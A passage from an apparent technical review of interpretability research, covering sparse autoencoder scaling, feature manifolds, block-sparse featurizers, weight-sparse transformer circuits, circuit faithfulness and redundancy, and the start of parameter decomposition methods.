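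The curve they fitted levels off at 76%, however large the dictionary or the training set. A different SAE design reached the same figure with only 32,000 features, but about 100 were active on each token instead of 32. The designs aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that limiting how many features are active can matter more than limiting how many are available. More varied training data didn't reliably reduce absorption either. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose with data diversity in the dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 features.

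The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used let us estimate roughly whether a larger dictionary shortens the whole description. The estimate uses the bound from the section on description length, with seven bits for each feature's strength. With a larger dictionary, it takes more bits to identify each active feature, but the errors left to correct are smaller. The last column shows roughly how many bits this saves compared with the smallest dictionary, if the errors are spread evenly over the 768 activations.

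| Dictionary size | L0 | Error | Bits per token for active features | Bits per token saved on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 202 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 345 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 449 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 482 |

The two effects almost cancel. After subtracting the savings, the totals lie between 509 and 586 bits, with the lowest at 49,152 features. That difference is small compared with the thousands of bits needed to correct the remaining errors at every size. Code length per token therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these dictionaries to another, which fits the conclusion that none of them is the correct one.

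These totals leave out the time it takes to learn the dictionary. At the earlier rate of one minute per feature, reading every feature takes 13 hours for the smallest dictionary and more than 1,600 for the largest, a 128-fold increase. The labels in the largest dictionary are also more likely to have exceptions that the reader can't see.

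## Replacing many features with fewer multidimensional ones

A larger dictionary gives readers more features to learn, but some of those features may be pieces of a single multidimensional feature. The most detailed example is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, determines where to end a line of text.

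### Counting characters

Many emails, court rulings and code files break lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word wouldn't fit. People can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't show how many characters each token has.

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding "aluminum", with its space and full stop, would take ten more, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit.

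The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two are usually active at once. Other families of features track the line width and the number of characters remaining in the line.

They then averaged the network's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a smooth curve that twists through about six dimensions. A curve or surface like this, along which a quantity varies continuously, is called a manifold. The count alone is enough to locate a point on this one. The ten features mark places along the curve, and mixing the nearest two or three approximates the positions between them well.

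The curve also affects what the model predicts. When the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

### One rotation instead of many pairs

To compute how much room is left on the line, the model has to compare the character count so far with the line width. Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, make this comparison. One such head responds to pairs of features such as "35 to 50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters". A full description in terms of features would list how strongly the head responds to each pair.

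The curve allows a shorter description, which is that the head rotates the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A circle shows why this works. Put a count of *c* characters at the angle *c*θ and a line width of *w* at *w*θ. If the head turns the counts by 5θ, the match between the two is

cos((*w* − *c* − 5)θ),

which is greatest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines instead, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak near the limit.

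A plain circle, however, separates nearby counts poorly. At two degrees per character, the match is 1.00 with five characters left and still 0.98 with ten. The extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which makes nearby counts easier to distinguish. The model also uses several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts, because a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others existed, since one head couldn't produce enough curvature. That prediction is good evidence that the geometric account helped them understand the mechanism.

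### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues consider the feature account true but needlessly complicated. They use the term "complexity tax" for the extra burden on readers who learn many small pieces and miss the structure that connects them.

They didn't measure this tax in bits or test it on readers. As a rough illustration, ten features for the count and ten for the line width would form 100 pairs, while a linear map between two six-dimensional spaces takes 36 numbers. That saving is modest, but there is a greater gain for a reader who already knows that counts come in order, because one sentence about the rotation describes every pair.

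Some of what the researchers learned didn't depend on the curve. They noticed that certain counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, and either description would have led them to those heads. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the line-break prediction, but a line break remained the top prediction for most of the 180 character pairs they tried.

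The researchers also used the features to find the curve. They had first tried training probes, with little success, because they didn't know that the model kept the count and the line width separate, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers ran them on text with known widths. The features were therefore better for searching, even though the curve better explained what the search had found. Gurnee and colleagues call their result an existence proof more than a general recipe.

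### How a manifold can use up a dictionary

Features *tile* a manifold when each covers one stretch of it, as the ten counting features do. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as more features covered shorter arcs. They worried that an SAE might keep tiling a common manifold instead of learning rare concepts.

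Suppose the *i*th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−1.5), and the most common one is a manifold. If the SAE uses *n* of its features on that manifold, the loss on the manifold is *n*^(−β), where a small β means the loss falls slowly. One more feature on the manifold lowers the total loss by about β*n*^(−(1+β)), while a feature for a new concept of rank *i* lowers it by *i*^(−1.5), in the same units. The total loss is lowest when these two reductions are equal. With β = 0.05 and 100 million features to allocate, about 97 million go to the manifold and only 3 million to other concepts.

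Michaud and colleagues got the same result in a simulation, where an SAE with room for 100 million features captured only 3 million. At these values, a dictionary ten times larger would capture only about five times as many concepts.

The simulation shows what could happen, but it is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. If frequencies fall as *i*^(−(1+α)), the problem arises only when β is smaller than α. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features in real SAEs are active. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and by their own formula the slope should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative.

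Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for points on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Features in real networks do vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against the problem. The line-breaking study also found that dictionaries of different sizes tiled the counting curve in nearly the same way, although a few features split according to line width.

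### Manifolds in an ordinary language model

Tiling can make features harder to interpret even if it doesn't use up the dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, colours and temperatures. Moving the activations from the centre of "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly.

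Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span each manifold. The researchers trained five types of SAE and found that, on average, none learned such a group. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. They call this *dilution*, where many overlapping features share a manifold and no small group accounts for it.

As a result, the label on a single feature may describe only part of a larger structure. Bhalla and colleagues also argue that changing one feature can push activations off the manifold, which would help explain why steering a model with single features often works badly. But people may find some tiled features easier to understand than a curve. Many SAEs represented calendar years with features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade, which is much like how people write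 years.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble manifolds by looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in science. Comparing the features' directions didn't work. They still regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

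### Building parts from blocks of directions

*Block-sparse featurizers* use multidimensional parts from the start. An SAE feature is one direction with one strength, while a block has several directions that become active together, so it can contribute any point in a small subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* introduced three designs and compared them with SAEs on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta.

Identifying blocks takes fewer bits than identifying their directions separately. Suppose there are 8,192 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. Identifying the active blocks takes 164 bits, while identifying the same 48 directions separately, from a dictionary of 24,576, would take 497.

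The researchers trained 288 featurizers and compared their code lengths at equal distortion. They counted the bits needed to name the active blocks, state the position within each one, correct the remaining errors, and send the dictionary. The earlier GPT-2 comparison didn't count the bits for corrections. Their main comparison allowed errors equal to 20% of the variance, because DINOv3 could lose that much detail and still classify images and divide them into regions almost as well, though estimating depth required more accuracy.

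In the design whose blocks have perpendicular directions, blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest codes. In a design with fewer constraints, the best size was one to three dimensions, where one dimension corresponds to an ordinary SAE. Code lengths differed little near the minimum, and the researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used only about three.

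This is better evidence for richer parts than comparing activation codes alone. But it still doesn't account for the effort of learning the dictionary, and a reader has more directions to learn for each block than for an SAE feature.

A block can also explain behavior that is puzzling when features are studied separately. Researchers had long known that InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation. A single block covered all orientations. Most of its variation went through one cycle per full turn of the curve, but 18% went through two, so that part has the same value when the curve is upside down. This explains why one family of neurons responds the same way to a curve in both positions.

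### Blocks can split too

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, in a related design, one block can hold a whole multidimensional feature if it is wide enough. Training doesn't always find that solution. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built artificial data from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved, and measured how much of each feature's variance the best-matching part recovered.

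| | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best regrouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best, but some manifolds were still split, usually between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular directions. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram aren't sure why. They developed a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature. On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

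Blocks of a fixed size can also be too large. A three-dimensional block sometimes held up to three straight-line features, which a reader would then have to separate. The researchers tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but none of the four selection methods they tested worked. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have temporarily increased the loss, so training left it there.

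### Transforms instead of lookup tables

The parts discussed so far describe what a network represents. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, applies the same idea to what a network computes. Language models contain layers called MLPs, which process each token's activations separately. Researchers often replace an MLP with a *transcoder*, a much wider layer in which few features are active at once.

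Transcoders turned addition into a lookup table, with features for cases such as a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Covering every pair of last digits this way takes 100 entries, and the table misses the structure that lets a network add with a few general operations. The proposed alternative is a mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

Here x is the list of activations. The factor with φ determines whether transform *t* is active and how strongly, and the matrix UₜVₜ determines what it does to x.

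The transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, where the rank is the number of independent directions a transform can write to. A transform of rank *r* has about *r* times as many parameters as a transcoder feature, or about 83 times as many on average in the mixture that worked best. With the same number of active parts, the smallest MOLTs reproduced a layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Those transcoders had 32 times as many parameters in total, so the MOLTs also had a much shorter dictionary. However, counting active parts favours MOLTs, because each active transform uses far more parameters than an active transcoder feature.

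*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) presents a similar, independently developed method that uses full-rank transforms with shared parameters. Lindsey and colleagues suspect their low-rank transforms have narrower, more interpretable roles, but say more work is needed to compare the two methods.

### Explaining the inside of a part

Each multidimensional part needs its own explanation, which may offset some of the benefit of having fewer parts. In MOLT, Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active, for example on Spanish text or full stops, but found it harder to tell what the transform did. Some transforms had clear roles in traces of particular outputs, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

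A block likewise needs two descriptions, one of when it is active and one of how it varies. *Structuring Sparsity* shows the variation by colouring parts of an image according to their position in the block. Moving around inside an image generator's blocks for hats and coffee changed the images gradually, but the researchers say the axes they moved along had no interpretable meaning. The counting curve was easier to explain because its one coordinate was a number people already use. Readers of bent curves in the COGAM experiment also knew what each axis measured.

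Newer work offers some reassurance about what a block responds to. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which uses objects as stand-ins for concepts, shows a group that responds to baseball gloves in six images, though this example was selected as an illustration. In *Structuring Sparsity*, the best single block detected image categories better than the best single SAE feature. But the researchers fitted a direction inside each block for every category, which gave the blocks more freedom to fit the categories than the SAE features had.

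The evidence on switching parts off is mixed. Removing the six-dimensional counting subspace had a specific effect. But in the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a clear effect, because most features were split across blocks. Single SAE features have this problem too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along a manifold in the activations match distances between the resulting output distributions. This supports moving activations along the manifold, but that requires finding the manifold first.

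### Beyond counts and images

Line breaking is a favourable case for the geometric approach because the model does it well, researchers can generate unlimited examples with known answers, and the important quantities are ordinary numbers. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for the steps that involved the meaning of words. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult when nobody knows how to parametrize a concept.

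The strongest measured results for blocks come from vision, where orientation and lighting vary continuously. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the advantage over SAEs to models that control robots, with features for the robot's position and its progress through a task. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that blocks may be the wrong kind of part for language and video, whose structure may be hierarchical or unfold over time. The manifolds in Llama show that some concepts in language models do vary continuously, but most of these are concepts like dates and temperatures, for which people already have a scale.

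## What circuit size shows about understanding

The features and blocks in the last two sections mostly describe what a network represents. Explaining a behaviour also requires knowing which parts work together to produce it, and researchers often judge such an explanation by how few parts it needs. A circuit with 12 nodes is easier to read than one with 1,000, but the number of nodes depends heavily on how the researchers searched for the circuit and what they counted as a part.

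### Pruning a network down to one task

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured circuits for 20 small, handwritten Python tasks. In each task, the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

The method attaches a switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers that pass through the network. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The method adjusts all the switches together to keep the model accurate on the task with as few nodes as possible. It then searches for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability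 of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, or nonzero weights between two nodes, that remain.

Fixing the loss makes circuit sizes comparable, since accepting more mistakes allows a smaller circuit. Even then, the reported circuit is only the smallest one the search found. Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for each model and task, and the early searches generally did poorly. When they picked nodes by estimated importance instead of learning the switches, the circuits were much larger.

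### Training with almost all weights at zero

Circuits in ordinary networks tend to be too large to understand, so Gao and colleagues trained new models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 999 in 1,000 weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

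Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. Part of this difference comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. If a dense model's circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, all 100 weights between them count as edges, whereas most of those weights would be zero in a sparse model. A replication that counted nodes, described below, found a less consistent advantage for sparse models.

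Setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but a less capable model. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and a more capable model by widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. For example, a hypothetical layer with 1,000 neurons and 20,000 nonzero weights has 20 weights per neuron. With 2,000 neurons and the same number of weights, it has ten per neuron. The wider model has more neurons, each with fewer connections, so a concept is more likely to have its own neuron, and a reader tracing one behaviour has fewer connections to follow.

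However, a wider model needs a longer full description. Recording which weights are nonzero takes roughly *K* log₂ *N* bits for *K* nonzero weights among *N* in total. Doubling the width roughly quadruples *N*, adding two bits per nonzero weight. Similarly, when an SAE's dictionary grows, each input needs fewer active parts but there are more parts to learn. The result is still good evidence for using many simple parts to explain single behaviours.

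### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The smallest closes strings, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
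2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the researchers froze everything else at its average, the model still did the task almost perfectly. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance across the 20 tasks.

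The circuit's four main components are the two neurons and two attention channels. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter on other inputs, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Still, a person could check 41 edges, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

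### A circuit that counts brackets

Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Each open bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The simplified diagram has seven nodes and four edges.

This account can be used to predict the model's mistakes. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, which it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also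 had the problem with long lists. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The diagram is much smaller than the neighbourhood it sits in, as the researchers' own counts show.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges that touch those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
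| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

For bracket counting, the researchers also left out 59 attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. They removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition if done carelessly. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Someone starting from the weights would have to consider about 1,500 edges, with no sign of which four matter for brackets.

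Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. This suggests that a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one, though the experiments covered only two features of a small model.

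### Circuits that pruning can invent

Pruning selects circuits that give the right answers, but the original model may not reach those answers the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on three English tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the tasks, but results on the third were mixed.

Drori then invented a nonsense task. Given a prompt like "when Rita went home", the model had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No normal language model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, in which the right answers were "she" and "he", took about ten nodes. Circuit size distinguished the real behaviour from the invented one, but by a smaller margin than one would hope.

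Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attended to the name instead attended equally to every word. This still worked because the circuit had kept only channels that were almost inactive on words other than names.

In one test, each prompt mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The original model was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many got almost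 every same-gender prompt wrong. These circuits were small and accurate on the pruning prompts, but they would have misled anyone who used them to predict the model's behaviour on other prompts.

Circuit size depends heavily on what replaces the deleted nodes. Drori mostly set them to zero, which gave much smaller circuits than using averages, but later judged that averages might have been more faithful. For matching a pronoun to a name, using averages would have meant about 100 nodes instead of ten. Networks also rescale their activations before the final output, which can amplify a weak signal from a pruned circuit. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, circuits became much larger for the same loss.

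Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar problem with setting neurons to zero. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and nothing suggested that they held information about any particular city.

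Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori says they have little bearing on whether training sparse models is worthwhile. The results also show that researchers shouldn't treat smaller circuits at equal loss as the goal, because a search that is free to choose what to delete can assemble a mechanism the model never used.

### Explaining weights one at a time

Researchers can also test sparse models without choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when individual nonzero weights matter. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions intended to predict which positions the weight affects. One function, for example, detected the words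 "import" and "from".

To test a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only at the positions the function picked out. Restoring it there had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it at all the other positions could undo no more than 25%. The function could pick out at most half the text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, also required the function to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

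| Model | Passed on the original text | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparse training clearly helped, though partly because each remaining weight has a larger effect on predictions. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect, and weights with tiny effects are hard to explain by this method.

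Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no robust explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zero weights, which do nothing, when they say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have a robust explanation. Some of the unexplained weights may have roles that the functions couldn't express, because the functions mostly tested one or two nearby tokens and couldn't check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

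One neuron appears to detect numbers, judging by its activations. Its nine input weights respond to different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. Describing these smaller parts separately is more precise than giving the neuron a single label, but it leaves the reader with nine descriptions instead of one. The descriptions also cover only when each weight matters, so the reader would still need to work out what the neuron does with the numbers.

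### Features or neurons

Most circuit research uses existing dense models, where the choice of part has an even larger effect on size. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared SAE features with neurons on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" after "the secretaries near the cars". They scored a circuit C by its share of the model's performance:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

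Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every part averaged and 2 with only the circuit active, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5.

About 100 features were enough to reach 0.5 in Pythia-70M, compared with about 1,500 neurons. The larger Gemma 2 2B required about 500 features or 50,000 neurons. These figures are weaker support for learned features than they appear to be, because the feature circuits could also include the part of the computation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues treated each of these leftovers as a single node, although each is a whole list of numbers with no interpretation. Performance fell sharply without the leftovers from the main stream of activations between layers.

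The neuron count also depended on what researchers counted as a neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the neurons together. Arora and Wu's team instead used the values just before this mixing, when each value still belongs to one neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating which neurons matter, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the same kind of task, and neuron circuits became about as small as SAE circuits.

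Circuit size in the same model can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on where in the layer researchers look, so the gap in Marks and colleagues' results is much weaker evidence for SAE features than it first appeared. Individual features may still be easier to understand than individual neurons, and crowdworkers in that study rated them as more interpretable.

Counting nodes also leaves out the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues selected edges as well, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Using larger parts doesn't necessarily make a circuit simpler. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that coarser methods marked components as important even though many of the neurons inside them are irrelevant. A circuit made of a few whole attention heads or layers can therefore look small only because each part contains so much.

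### Graphs that people regroup by hand

An *attribution graph* traces the computation behind one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from the features of a transcoder variant in which each feature can write to all later layers. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers say is too much to interpret at once.

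The researchers therefore group nodes into *supernodes*. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so they treat the three as one. When they suppressed whole groups, the effects were mostly what the simplified graph predicted.

Arora and colleagues did much the same with neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Arora and colleagues still consider a reasonably complete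 circuit too large for a person to interpret easily.

In both studies, small parts helped researchers find the mechanism, but the explanation people read consisted of a few larger parts. The same was true of the features that led researchers to the character-counting curve. Grouping need not take much human time. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes a language model that sorts features into groups based on their descriptions. The paper reports that, on two-step questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups received automated scores as high as those of human-made groups, though such scores have the weaknesses described earlier.

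These graphs also leave out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Readers can't easily combine the graphs into an account of the whole network either. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice but would mislead anyone who read the weights directly. An essay on the weight-sparse work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the main advantage of zero weights is that they avoid this interference, and calls the expense of training their "terrible cost".

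### Several circuits for one behaviour

Finding one small circuit for a behaviour may not settle how the model produces it, because other circuits may work equally well. In small networks that compute XOR, researchers can check every candidate circuit, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many that work perfectly, each with several valid interpretations.

Larger models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They searched for one circuit, then for a second with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but both were right every time. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the roughly 32,500 possible edges, would share about 46.

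Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If many edges each add a small amount to the output, different sets of edges can have almost the same total. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with network size that such near-matches are unavoidable. As long as the right answer has a clear lead, these small differences don't change which answer the model gives.

The circuits found in 20 searches shared an important core, which is some evidence against the researchers' conclusion that there is no single mechanism for the task. All the circuits had 11 edges in common, while random sets of that size would almost certainly have none. Those 11 edges alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely affected accuracy, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The core wasn't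 strictly necessary, since the researchers found other circuits that avoided all three edges when they treated the task's two word orders separately.

Differences in wiring may also be less meaningful than they look. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and the internal activations were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained models to use two different rules and correctly told the rules apart with their tests.

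Makou and colleagues found a flaw in how researchers often score circuits. Many tests keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, including connections the circuit doesn't list. Keeping the unlisted connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem both small and accurate when its accuracy depends on connections outside it.

Redundancy matters most to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. Yavuz examined an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer a *Lion King* riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Using three smaller models and similar two-step questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets by copying in their values from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". Copying all 12 usually produced the same change, and between one and eight were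 enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone, so finding one small group that controls an answer doesn't rule out others.

### What a task leaves out

All these methods except the single-weight test start from prompts for a behaviour someone has already chosen. A developer looking for misaligned behaviour may not know which prompts would reveal it. The string-closing circuit shows how a model handles quotation marks, but it doesn't show what the model does with the other 32 edges of the same components or with the rest of its weights.

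It is also unclear whether circuits for complicated behaviour would be similarly small. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao's forum post about the work (2025), asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that some behaviours may have no simple description.

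One of the researchers' proposals is to train a sparse counterpart only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, rather than trying to explain the whole model. That would save a great deal of computation, but they would first need examples of the behaviour, and they could still miss a form of deception that those examples don't include.

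## Splitting a network's weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition, unlike a search for a circuit, starts with the weights and tries to split all of them into pieces that people can study separately. It follows both routes to an understandable model by looking for simple pieces and trying to use few of them on any input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Dropping any of these requirements would allow a useless answer. If components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one component. If an input could use any number of them, every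 weight could be its own component. If they didn't have to add up to the weights, they might reproduce the output in a way unrelated to how the network computes it.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that these weights should form one component, and that deleting it shouldn't affect the output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

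### From APD to VPD

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up only a fixed number of the most important components and trains the sum to reproduce the original output. APD largely worked on three toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance. But Apollo Research, where the team worked, says the results took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed several mechanisms.

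Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure five months later. One problem was memory, since every APD component contains as many numbers as the whole network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) instead writes each weight matrix W as a sum of *rank-one* pieces:

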